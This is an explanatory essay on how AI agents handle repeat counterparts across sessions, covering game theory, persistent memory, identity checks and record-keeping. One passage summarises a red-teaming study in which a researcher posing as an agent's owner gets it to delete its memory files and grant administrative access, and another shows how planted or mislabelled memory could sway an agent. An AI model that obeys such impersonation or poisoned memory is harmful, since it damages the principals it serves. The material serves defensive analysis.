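# How AI agents should handle repeated dealings with the same counterpart across sessions

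## What changes when a counterpart returns

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a person or organisation, with some freedom in how it does so. Many of these tasks, such as buying, selling, booking, bargaining and settling complaints, involve another party, and the agent often deals with the same party again. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has long covered how to treat a returning party. For AI agents, this is also an engineering problem, because a language model keeps nothing from earlier dealings unless someone builds it a memory.

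For example, a small firm's AI purchasing agent might order 1,000 boxes from the same supplier every month and pay in advance. The supplier's sales agent, also an AI, can then have all 1,000 delivered, or send 900 and keep the full payment. If the two firms were never going to trade again, the supplier would gain from the short delivery and the matter would end there. But another order is due next month, and by then the purchasing agent has to decide how the missing 100 boxes should affect its dealings with the supplier.

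### Principals and counterparts

The firm is the purchasing agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The supplier's agent is its counterpart, meaning the person, organisation or AI agent on the other side of a dealing. A counterpart can ask, offer, complain or threaten, and the purchasing agent should weigh all of this as information rather than follow it as instructions. This is harder to build than it sounds because everything reaches a language model as text, and "pay the next three months now" from the supplier looks much like the same line from the firm's owner.

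A counterpart can be a supplier, a customer or a rival. To the sales agent, the purchasing firm is a customer, and customers can cheat too, for example by claiming refunds for boxes that arrived intact. A rival firm's agent may bid against the purchasing agent for the same delivery slot every week, even though they have no contract with each other.

Returning users are hard to classify because the same person can be a principal on one matter and a counterpart on another. A customer who tells a shop's service agent to find an order is giving it instructions, and so is partly its principal. When the same customer asks for a second refund on one parcel, the agent is acting for the shop, and the customer is a counterpart on that request. Another instance of the agent's own model can also be a counterpart. If one firm rents a model from a developer for buying and another rents the same model for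 selling, sharing a model doesn't make the two instances allies.

### What a language model keeps between sessions

A language model turns input text into output text. Its numerical weights ordinarily stay fixed while it is in use, so a conversation does not change them. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, defines the model's input as a conversation, which is a list of messages that each have a role marking their source (OpenAI, the application's developer, the user, the model itself or a tool). In a typical application, software sends the model the whole list, including any new messages, for each reply, so the model can refer back to something from ten minutes ago. Each new session, meaning one bounded conversation or transaction, starts with a fresh list.

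Information carries over between sessions only if it is saved in persistent memory, which is stored text or data that software loads into later sessions. For the purchasing agent, software has to record that the firm paid for 1,000 boxes in March and received 900. When an order to the same supplier comes up in April, the software has to find that note and put it into the model's input before the agent decides anything.

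When an agent orders from a supplier, the session contains no information about how the order turned out, because someone counts the boxes on the loading dock days after the session closes. Unless the warehouse system or a member of staff adds that count to the agent's memory, the memory will hold only a polite exchange and a paid invoice, and the supplier will look fine even if boxes were missing.

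An agent can also fail to load records it has kept. OpenAI explains that when a ChatGPT conversation outgrows what the model can process, the system truncates it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see. A long trading history runs into the same limit, so a shortfall from eleven months ago can be on file but missing from the model's input when it is needed.

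### One order, taken alone

The standard game-theory model of the temptation to ship short is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without first seeing the other's choice. Defecting means gaining at the other's expense by breaking the deal or withholding cooperation. For the example to fit this model, the purchasing agent needs a temptation too, so suppose that it pays by card and can reverse the charge while the lorry is on the road. The payoffs below are in arbitrary units of profit, with the purchasing firm's first.

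| | Supplier delivers in full | Supplier delivers short |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer lets the payment stand | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Buyer reverses the payment | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the payment stands, the supplier earns 3 from a full delivery and 5 from a short one. If the buyer reverses the payment, the supplier earns 0 from a full delivery and 1 from a short one. The sales agent therefore does better by shipping short, whatever the buyer does. The payoffs are symmetrical, so the purchasing agent likewise does better by reversing the payment. Both agents defect, and cleverer agents would only do so faster. Each side earns 1, when both would have earned 3 by cooperating.

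Preventing the buyer from reversing the charge does not help much. The supplier then moves last and gains by shipping less than was ordered, and a buyer who foresees this does not place the order.

### When further orders make honesty pay

Now let the orders repeat. Write δ for the continuation probability, the chance that the two sides will deal again after the present session. The expected number of orders, counting the present one, is 1/(1 − δ), so a δ of 0.9 means ten orders on average. Unbroken honest trade is worth this much to each side:

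3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

What a defection is worth depends on the answer it gets. Suppose that a single defection ends cooperation for good, and both sides defect in every later order. The defector takes 5 once and 1 each time after that, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honest trade does at least as well when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. The numerator is what the defector gains today, and the denominator is the gap between the best payoff in the table and the payoff after the relationship breaks down.

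Suppose instead that each side copies the other's last move (tit-for-tat). A supplier that ships short once and then returns to full deliveries gets 5 now, 0 on the next order when the buyer retaliates, and 3 on each order after that. Honest trade would have earned it 3 on each of the first two orders, so shipping short gains it nothing if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, which gives δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3. If the supplier also keeps copying the buyer, its payoffs alternate between 5 and 0 indefinitely, and the threshold is the same.

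Copying needs a higher δ because it punishes less. The table gives the expected total for a would-be defector at three values of δ.

| δ | Honest trade throughout | One defection, cooperation ends for good | One defection, then both sides copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

If the probability of another deal is 0.4, the supplier does better by cheating, however the buyer responds. At 0.6, the supplier stays honest only if the buyer threatens to end trade permanently. At 0.9, the buyer can also keep the supplier honest by threatening to copy its last move, which allows the two firms to return to normal trade after one cheats.

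These calculations assume that both sides observe deliveries and payments without error, and that every order is the same size. The second assumption matters because a long run of honest small orders is weak evidence of how a supplier will handle a very large one. At δ = 0.9, a defector gains 2 points from an ordinary shortfall but, if the break is permanent, loses 2 points on each later order, or 18 in expectation. If one order were ten times the usual size, with all its payoffs scaled to match, shipping short would gain 20, and even a supplier with a spotless history would do better to cheat.

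A known end date is worse for cooperation. If both sides know that the contract stops after the twelfth order, the twelfth is a single meeting, and both defect. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the eleventh, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier order. Cooperation in this model depends on neither side knowing which order is the last.

It also depends on memory. Let m be the sales agent's estimate of the chance that the buyer's software keeps any record of past deliveries. If it does, one short delivery ends cooperation for good. If it does not, the purchasing agent keeps paying in full and the supplier can earn 5 every month by cheating. Cheating every month is then worth 5 + δ(m × 1 + (1 − m) × 5)/(1 − δ), and honest trade is worth at least as much only when δ × m ≥ 1/2. With δ at 0.9, m has to be at least 0.56. So even when two firms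 expect to trade for years, the sales agent may do best by treating every order as the only one if it doubts that the buyer keeps a record. The buyer can still use a record that the supplier does not know about to decide its next move, but that record does not deter the supplier from cheating.

### Why the theory does not choose a norm

Even when δ is high, outcomes other than honest trade can be stable. In this game, each side can secure an average of 1 by always defecting, whatever the other does. Game theory's folk theorem shows that any pattern of play that gives both sides more than 1 on average can be stable if δ is close enough to 1. This means that some pair of strategies sustains the pattern, and neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

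Many of those patterns are undesirable. Suppose the supplier alternates between full and short deliveries each month, the purchasing agent always pays, and both sides defect permanently if either departs from this pattern. The supplier averages about 4 points an order and the buyer about 1.5. This arrangement is stable at δ = 0.9. When a full delivery is due, the buyer gets 15.8 points over the rest of the relationship by paying and 14 by reversing the charge. When a short delivery is due, it gets 14.2 by paying and 10 by reversing the charge. A purchasing agent that considered only its own firm's future profit would therefore keep paying a supplier that cheats it every other month. Honest trade is also stable at the same δ, as is mutual cheating from the first order onwards.

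So something outside the payoffs has to determine which norm applies. It might be trade custom, a contract, or the principals' instructions. For AI agents, it might also be the rules that developers publish and train their models to follow.

### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models. It defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and users. Everyone and everything else in a conversation is a non-principal, including other people, other AI agents, and inputs such as documents, search results and tool outputs. In one example close to the purchasing agent's position, Claude negotiates for one person against an AI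 agent that represents another, and that agent may also be an instance of Claude.

Askell and colleagues ask Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, without representing that party's interests. If the other party is an AI agent, they ask Claude to be courteous as long as the agent maintains basic courtesy too. Claude need not follow the agent's instructions, and it can treat the agent with suspicion once it becomes clear that the agent is adversarial or acting with ill intent.

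Courtesy between agents is thus reciprocal, a mild form of copying the other side's last move. Honesty does not depend on how the other side behaves, and Askell and colleagues want Claude to bring the same core values to its dealings with AI systems as with people in the same roles. On that reading, a purchasing agent that runs on Claude could stop paying in advance after a supplier delivers too little, but could not invent a complaint to get its money back. The January 2026 text seems to be the latest edition. The version on Anthropic's website, *Claude's Constitution*, had almost the same preface in late November.

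Dealings between two copies of one model raise a further difficulty. In functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares described, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. If the buying copy and the selling copy compute the same function on the same question, they will reach the same answer. They will either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each, so cooperation is better even if they meet only once. Mowshowitz points out in *Claude's Constitutional Structure* that the constitution does not explicitly discuss this theory.

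The two copies face slightly different questions, though, because one has a buyer's instructions and the other has a seller's. Let q be the chance that their choices match, whether a copy cooperates or defects. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating is better only when q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Having the same developer is not enough to show that q is that high.

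OpenAI issued a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to models' need for good judgement in situations that their instructions do not address. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command, the rules about whose instructions count, fundamentally unchanged.

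In the 2025 edition, that chain runs from fixed root rules down through OpenAI's system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and weak defaults. Tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages are at the bottom and have no authority. However, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI clarified in the October 2025 edition that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

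A supplier's email belongs in that bottom class, and so does a stored copy of it. But the application, not the model, assigns the roles. If the software passes the supplier's messages in as user messages, it gives the supplier a user's authority. Memory can lead to the same mistake more slowly. For example, the supplier might write "as agreed, all orders are prepaid", a summariser might record this without attributing it to the supplier, and the software might load the summary among the developer's instructions the next month. The supplier's claim would then look like the firm's own policy.

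The 2026 edition adds guidance on memory. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adjust to what it knows of a user's history, but should not overgeneralise from it, let it override the details of the present request, or reveal private information. Most of this would also be good advice for handling a supplier's history, but the subsection's stated purpose is to work out what people want, whereas the purchasing agent has to work out whether a counterpart will keep its word.

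Both companies describe intended behaviour. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude might not always live up to the constitution. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

These rules don't settle how a model should treat the supplier in April. The constitution permits suspicion once ill intent is clear, but it leaves open whether a note from an earlier session can make it clear, how long the suspicion should last, and what the supplier could do to end it. It is also doubtful that one delivery of 900 boxes shows ill intent, since a miscount would look the same. OpenAI's chain of command ranks instructions, so it doesn't cover a short delivery. Both developers let businesses that deploy their models give more specific directions within set limits. For now, the small firm has to write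 its own policy on how much weight to give a supplier's past conduct.

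## Checking that it is the same counterpart

The purchasing agent has to identify the counterpart before it can apply any policy on past conduct. An April message under the supplier's name might come from the address the supplier used in March or from a new one. The program that wrote it might have replaced the March program last week.

### What "the same" can mean

A counterpart has several identities. One is the account, such as an email address or a login. Another is the legal person, here the company that signs the contract and receives the payment. A model writes the messages, following a system prompt (the company's standing instructions), and an employee may supervise both. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

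Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish in *How to Count AIs* between "thin" identity, which ties an AI's actions to the people responsible for it, and "thick" identity, which identifies the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with stable goals. They consider thick identity much harder to establish, because one agent is often a shifting group of instances that run on several models and can copy themselves, merge or vanish.

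If the supplier replaces its agent's model after the short delivery, the supplier should still be held responsible, because it kept the payment for 100 boxes it never sent and the old model gained nothing. If changing models cleared the supplier's record, it could cheat repeatedly and switch models each time.

Whether the next delivery will be short depends on what caused the last shortfall. Replacing the old sales agent may fix the problem if it sold stock that the warehouse did not have, but not if the owner told staff to ship short. The purchasing agent often can't tell which happened, so it should keep its claim for the missing boxes but be less confident in its forecast for April. Similarly, three spotless years are weaker evidence that a newly installed sales agent will quote stock honestly than they were for the old one, though they are still some evidence about the warehouse.

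Arbel and colleagues would object that penalizing the responsible humans is not enough, since they cannot watch every decision their agents make. They propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which people would own and AIs would run. A court could seize its assets. The purchasing agent has no comparable power. It can withhold orders and payments, but this affects only the supplier.

When a customer's account passes to someone else, the blame for past misuse should stay with the person who misused it. Suppose someone makes three false refund claims and a flatmate later takes over the login. The flatmate didn't keep the refunds, and should start as a newcomer with neither the account's bad marks nor its good ones. If the good marks carried over, a fraudster would have a reason to buy a well-regarded account and use it for one large fraud.

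It is harder to judge whether a counterpart is still the same after the whole company is sold. The company remains the same legal person and keeps its debts, but the people who decided to cheat may have left. The A-corp rules, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) summarises them, would require owners to identify themselves and put every change of ownership on public record, so a trading partner could at least see that control had changed.

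### Two ways to get it wrong

The agent can blame a newcomer for what somebody else did, or it can fail to recognise an offender who returns under a new name. Guarding against either mistake makes the other more likely.

Suppose one new supplier in twenty is a past offender under a new identity. The purchasing agent compares each newcomer's wording, prices and location with its records, which flags 80 per cent of the offenders and 5 per cent of the honest firms. Out of 1,000 newcomers, it flags 40 offenders and about 48 honest firms, so a flagged newcomer is more likely to be honest than not. Wording is especially poor evidence in dealings between AI agents, because two unrelated suppliers that use the same model may write almost identical emails.

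Even a perfect record does little to deter short deliveries if the buyer usually can't match it to the supplier responsible. If the supplier ships short every month under a new name, and the buyer pays every apparent newcomer in full, the supplier does as well as if the buyer had never recorded the short deliveries. The earlier condition on record-keeping therefore applies here too, once the chance that the buyer keeps a record is replaced by the chance that it recognises the supplier behind a new name.

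### Why newcomers pay for free names

AI agents can get new names with almost no effort or expense. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a company has to register a subsidiary, whereas an AI agent can create more agents with no registration and no record of the authority each acts under. Arbel and colleagues reckon that starting a new instance of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a person's identity or manufacturing a corporate one.

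In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) analyzed what happens when people can change their names for free, with internet forums and auction sites in mind. In their model, a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma in rounds, with partners assigned at random. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. In every round, a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of new players arrives. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but a player can take a new name for free, and others then can't distinguish that player from a new arrival.

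If players couldn't change their names, a mild rule would be enough to sustain cooperation. Each player would cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. This rule fails when players can change their names freely, because a player can defect, take a new name and be treated as a cooperative newcomer. A harsher rule, under which everybody defects forever after any single defection, works in theory. In a large population, though, somebody soon defects by mistake, and cooperation ends for everyone.

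One convention does survive, which Friedman and Resnick call paying your dues. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who defect against them just often enough that a player gains nothing by cheating and starting again as a newcomer. With α at 0.1, players stay for ten rounds on average, and if mistakes are rare, an established player has to defect in about 58 per cent of its meetings with newcomers. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95. A player who stays long enough recovers some of this loss from later arrivals, but honest newcomers bear it without having done anything wrong.

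Friedman and Resnick also proved that no other equilibrium does appreciably better when the population is large and mistakes sometimes happen. Established players must expect to earn enough more than newcomers that nobody gains by defecting and coming back under a new name. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to let established players take from newcomers, because one side gains part of what the other loses. A trial period of small orders is less efficient in this model because both sides forgo profit.

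In ordinary trade, established traders can impose dues on newcomers without cheating anyone. Friedman and Resnick give the example of eBay sellers who waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, but shipped to established buyers at once. The purchasing agent could likewise ask an unknown supplier to ship first and wait for payment until the warehouse has counted the boxes. An entry fee or deposit would also discourage changes of name, but a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat will keep out poorer honest traders.

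The argument is weaker if the agent records conduct under the company rather than under an email address or the name of the counterpart's agent. A dishonest owner can still set up a new company, but that takes paperwork, a bank account and time, so the agent can impose smaller dues on newcomers.

### What identification can prove in 2026

To keep a record of a company's conduct, an agent has to know which messages come from that company, and the tools for this are only partly in place. Many agents carry API keys or bearer tokens, strings of characters that give whoever presents them access to a service. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards institute NIST, warns that these strings do not prove identity. It recommends giving every agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

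Digital signatures are stronger. The sender signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge it. A registry can then link the key to a name. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes one such system, which connects an agent to an internet domain. The system's specifications are still drafts, and each application sets its own rules for what an identified agent may do.

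Recognising a counterpart's domain or device does not establish which company is behind it. Kech (2026), in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, notes that a hardware key can show that a particular agent runs on a particular device, but not that it represents a licensed importer in Rotterdam. Kech heads the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), whose system gives more than 3.4 million legal entities a standard identifier. A signed version, the vLEI, lets a counterpart check both the organisation and the role of whoever acts for it. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes another credential that would state what an agent is authorised to do. GLEIF has a stake in this approach, and a small box supplier may well have no such identifier yet.

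Payment networks are further along. Since December 2025, Visa and Mastercard have processed payments initiated by agents, according to GLEIF. Their systems mainly help a seller confirm that a buyer's agent had permission to pay, and don't help that agent identify the supplier. A common official guideline is some way off, because NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is still soliciting comments through its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

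| Check | What it proves if it succeeds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Display name or email signature | Someone typed the name | Who typed it |
| API key or bearer token | The sender has the string | Whether the sender stole it |
| Signature that matches a key on file | The sender controls the same key as before | Who controls the key now |
| Registry entry with a matching key | The agent belongs to a given domain and its registration is current | Which company runs the domain |
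| Organisational credential | The company, and the role of whoever acts for it | Whether the company keeps its word |
| Call to a number already on file | Someone at the old contact confirms the message | Whether that person is honest or has authority |

Credentials for individual agents may also expire too soon to link dealings over a long period. GLEIF expects agents to work in groups on small tasks for limited periods, and companies to issue and revoke the agents' credentials often. A supplier might then send a different agent every month, each with valid credentials, and only the company's identifier would link them.

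### When people misrepresented themselves to agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows how agents with persistent memory can mishandle identity. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to mislead a small group of agents that had email accounts and shared a chat server with people. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5.

In one case, a researcher whom an agent already distrusted adopted the display name of the agent's owner. In the same conversation, the agent noticed that the account number had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private conversation under the owner's name. The agent's earlier suspicion did not carry over, so it accepted the name and followed instructions to delete its memory files and hand over administrative access. Those files included the agent's records of dealings with people,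 so a counterpart who got this far could erase the evidence of their own past conduct.

Later, someone posing as the owner told an agent about an invented emergency and falsely accused a named person of causing it. Because the agent didn't identify the speaker correctly, it sent the accusation to its entire mailing list.

Two agents did better when a researcher wrote from an unfamiliar address, claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both refused to believe it. But their check was circular, because they messaged the owner's chat account to ask whether the owner still controlled it, and a thief using that account would also have said yes. They then rejected every other form of proof offered, one of them because accepting it would mean "letting you define what counts as proof". That reasoning is sound, but it would have left an owner who really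 had lost the accounts with no way to prove their identity.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for single counterexamples, so their cases don't show how often agents fail. Several researchers had tried the borrowed name and failed before one succeeded, and the set-up didn't follow the agent software's own security recommendations. The name also belonged to a principal. Someone posing as a supplier would have less authority to exploit, but could take advantage of the same gap between sessions.

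### When the supplier writes from a new address

Suppose the April message comes from an address the purchasing agent has never seen. The sender says the supplier has changed its email system, describes the March order correctly and asks for payment into a new bank account.

A reasonable rule of thumb is to check whenever p × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the sender is not the supplier, L is what the firm would lose by acting on a false message, and c is the cost of the check. If the boxes cost £4,000 and p is 2 per cent, the expected loss from prepaying is £80, well above the cost of a phone call. A question about delivery hours puts almost nothing at risk, so the agent can answer it without checking. A request to use new bank details puts later payments at risk as well, and it raises p, because a thief would make the same request.

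The agent could discuss prices with the new address without any check. It could place an order on the company's name alone if it paid only after the goods were counted on the loading dock. Before prepaying or changing the bank details, it should have someone call the number that was on file before the message arrived. A year's contract, or an order ten times the usual size, would justify requiring an organisational credential or a signed agreement between people at both firms.

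The phone number in the new email is no use for this, since the sender supplied it. The sender's knowledge of the March order also proves little, because anyone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox would know about it. They could also answer a query sent to the old address.

Until the check succeeds, the agent should treat the sender as a newcomer and give it no credit for the supplier's good deliveries. It should also keep the sender's behaviour out of the supplier's conduct record, where the agent stores what the supplier did in past dealings. Otherwise a rival could ruin the supplier's record by breaking promises in its name. If the old number no longer works, the sender may still be the real supplier and have lost its old contact details, so the agent should pass the matter to a person at the firm, who can look up the company's registered office and write to it.

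### How much a person should have to reveal

A company gives up little privacy by proving who it is, but a customer asking a shop for a refund may give up a lot. The shop's agent needs to know whether this customer has already claimed twice for the same parcel, and it can check that in the account's history without asking for a passport or even a real name.

Real names may not improve conduct much. Moore (2021), in *Online anonymity*, reports that stable pseudonyms made online discussion more civil than real names did. This is only indirect evidence about refunds, where a customer can make money by misbehaving.

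Friedman and Resnick designed a stronger form of pseudonym, which each person can get only once per "arena", such as an auction site. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity, then signs the new pseudonym without seeing it, much like signing the outside of a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Other traders can check the signature, but nobody can trace the pseudonym to its owner. In their model, this restores nearly full cooperation, and newcomers who use such a pseudonym owe no dues. However, it requires an intermediary that everyone accepts, and a cheat could still borrow a friend's identity. A pseudonym that covered every shop would expose serial fraud sooner, but it would also link all of a person's purchases.

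Most shops have nothing like this, and NIST describes work on binding agents' credentials to individual users as still at an early stage. Shops have to rely on accounts, payment cards and delivery addresses, and matching by address can lead them to blame one flatmate for another's claims. A shop can use the same p × L test to limit how much evidence of identity it asks for. A £10 refund rarely justifies checking more than the account, while a third claim for an expensive laptop might justify asking for proof of identity, as far as data-protection law allows. For employees, the purchasing agent can usually avoid the problem by recording the short delivery against the supplier without naming the dispatcher who loaded the lorry.

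## What to record about past conduct, and for how long

Once the purchasing agent knows it is dealing with the same supplier, it can look up what happened in March if the firm chose to keep a record. An agent that keeps no records between sessions is simpler to build, and there are serious arguments for leaving it that way.

### The case for a fresh start

Suppose the firm pays every supplier only after the warehouse has counted the boxes. A supplier that ships 900 boxes gets paid for 900, so it gains nothing by shipping short, whether or not the buyer remembers the supplier. Terms like these protect each order separately and treat a newcomer and a ten-year partner alike, so honest newcomers don't face worse terms because of what strangers did.

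An incorrect record can also do lasting damage. If the warehouse miscounted in March, an agent without memory makes one mistaken complaint, while an agent with a record may treat an honest supplier as a cheat all year. The supplier usually can't see the entry, so it can't dispute it. A thief can also steal stored memory, and a counterpart can try to plant text in it.

Counterparts also change. If entries expire, a supplier that has dismissed the manager who ordered a short delivery can regain a clean record without having to persuade anyone. The case for expiry is stronger for people, who may have to live with an old entry for decades. Many legal systems let old bankruptcies and minor convictions lapse for the same reason.

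### The case for memory

Safe terms cost the buyer money. If suppliers give 2 per cent off for prepayment, an agent that never prepays gives up £80 on each monthly order of £4,000, or £960 a year, even with suppliers that have never shipped short. Paying only after counting the goods also moves the risk to the supplier, because a buyer could falsely claim a short delivery every month if nobody kept a record of its conduct. Payment terms can't cover some promises, such as a promise to serve this buyer first in a shortage, because they take too long to test.

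An agent without memory also cannot reciprocate. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* points out that players who remember nothing can use only unconditional strategies, such as cooperating with a fixed probability. A supplier that knows this has no reason to expect that cheating the agent on one order will change how the agent treats it on the next.

Experiments with people and with language models support this. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (2021), Ma, Zhang and colleagues had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation fell to about 10 per cent among students who saw no history, but ended above 50 per cent among those who saw at least one past round with their partner. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues ran the same game with seven language models. Without any history, cooperation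 ranged from 3 to 82 per cent across the models. When they could see one past round, all seven cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time.

It also helps to remember the results of one's own policy. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* models populations whose members copy strategies with high payoffs. Players with perfect memory of their payoffs cooperated more than players with limited memory, and the gap was widest where cooperation brought a large benefit. A firm that judged prepayment by its last order alone might drop the practice after one bad order, even if prepaying had saved it money for years.

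Memory helps honest counterparts too, because the agent can weigh one short delivery against a supplier's 36 full ones. The firm also can't recover £400 for missing boxes if its agent has forgotten them.

The case for memory is stronger for the purchasing agent, because it prepays the same supplier every month. A fresh start is a better default for small one-off purchases and most customer questions. An entry that could not change any later decision is not worth the risk of keeping.

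### What a sound entry contains

A useful entry lets someone who was not there work out what happened and check it. An entry for the March order might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Counterpart | The supplier's registered company. The order came through its usual signed channel |
| What was promised | 1,000 boxes by 10 March, for £4,000 paid in advance on 3 March |
| What happened | 900 boxes arrived on 10 March |
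| Evidence | Warehouse count on the day, by one person, not repeated. Signed delivery note for ten pallets of 100 |
| Counterpart's explanation | Supplier's agent, 12 March: "one pallet was left at our depot". Nobody has checked this |
| What was done about it | The firm asked for 100 boxes or £400 on 11 March. Claim still open |
| Review date | When the claim closes, or 10 June if that comes first |

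The alternative is to record a verdict, such as "Dishonest supplier. Ships short." This is shorter and easier to act on, but it includes a motive that nobody observed. It also omits the size and frequency of the shortfall, so an agent that reads it later can't tell whether the supplier once failed to send a tenth of an order or regularly sends nothing.

The full entry is also easier to correct than the verdict when new facts arrive. The delivery note in the example lists ten pallets, which contradicts the supplier's story that one never left the depot. A person who reads the full entry would notice this and might search the warehouse. If the tenth pallet turns up behind another delivery, the agent can correct the count and withdraw the claim. The agent couldn't tell from the verdict alone that the discovery is relevant.

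The explanation has its own field because it is the supplier's claim, and the agent should keep it separate from the account of what happened. It still belongs in the entry because if the supplier blames a forgotten pallet three times in a year, the repetition is informative even if each excuse was plausible at the time.

Orders delivered in full need entries too, though one line each is enough. If an agent records only failures, its record of a counterpart will look worse the longer the relationship lasts, and the agent won't be able to tell one failure in 37 orders from one failure in two orders.

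### When a longer history makes agents cooperate less

The agent need not read all of these stored records before each order. Liu and colleagues had two or three copies of the same language model play a game together for up to 500 rounds. They varied how many past rounds the copies could see (0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80) and ran each setting three times. They told the copies that each round had a 99 per cent chance of being followed by another, and asked them to maximise long-run payoff and to reason in writing before each move.

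In all four games, players can gain at the others' expense. One is the prisoner's dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but whoever claimed less gets a bonus of 2 and the other loses 2. In the Public Goods Game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which then grows by half and is split equally among everyone. In the Trust Game, each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, but one player can get 20 by defecting alone.

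In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the history grew, a pattern Liu and colleagues call the memory curse. The effect varied widely by model and game. As the window grew from 2 to 80 rounds in the Trust Game, cooperation by GPT-OSS-120B fell from 92.7 to 7.3 per cent, but by Mistral-7B only from 37.8 to 34.8 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the game closest to the monthly box order, five of the seven models, including GPT-OSS-120B, cooperated almost without exception at every window from 1 to 80 rounds.

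A defection and every retaliation that follows it each stay in view for as many rounds as the window is long. With 80 rounds in view instead of 2, words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer in the models' written reasoning, by 57 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, while words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as frequent.

To test whether the cause was the length of the history or its content, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. In a separate experiment, they left the history unchanged and told the models to answer without written reasoning. These are the Trust Game cooperation rates, in per cent, for the five models tested in both experiments.

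| Model | Last 2 rounds | Last 80 rounds | 78 invented rounds, then the last 2 | Last 80 rounds, no written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 84.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 36.3 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0 | 2.2 | 87.9 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

The invented history was as long as the real one, so length alone can't explain the collapse. All five models also cooperated more when they saw the invented rounds than when they saw only the last two real ones. So besides hiding old defections, the false history made the models more trusting than hardly any history would have. A supplier that planted a clean record in the buyer's memory could expect the same benefit.

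Leaving out the reasoning had mixed effects. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rate rose from 6.9 to 100 per cent, but Gemma-3-12B stopped cooperating almost entirely. GPT-OSS-120B, which is not in the table, still fell from 90.6 to 1.6 per cent when the window grew from 2 to 80 rounds. A purchasing agent also needs to reason to notice when a delivery note contradicts an excuse.

Liu and colleagues also paired a copy that saw 2 rounds with a copy that saw 80. In the Trust Game, the copy with the shorter memory cooperated more in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points, and the mixed pairs cooperated less than pairs with two short memories. They describe distrust as contagious, but their three-player results are less uniform. Groups of Llama-4-Scout-17B that mixed long and short memories contributed about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent when all three had short memories.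 They call the short-memory copy a "forgiver", but that label is too favourable, because a buyer in its position would keep paying in full while the supplier kept delivering less than it ordered.

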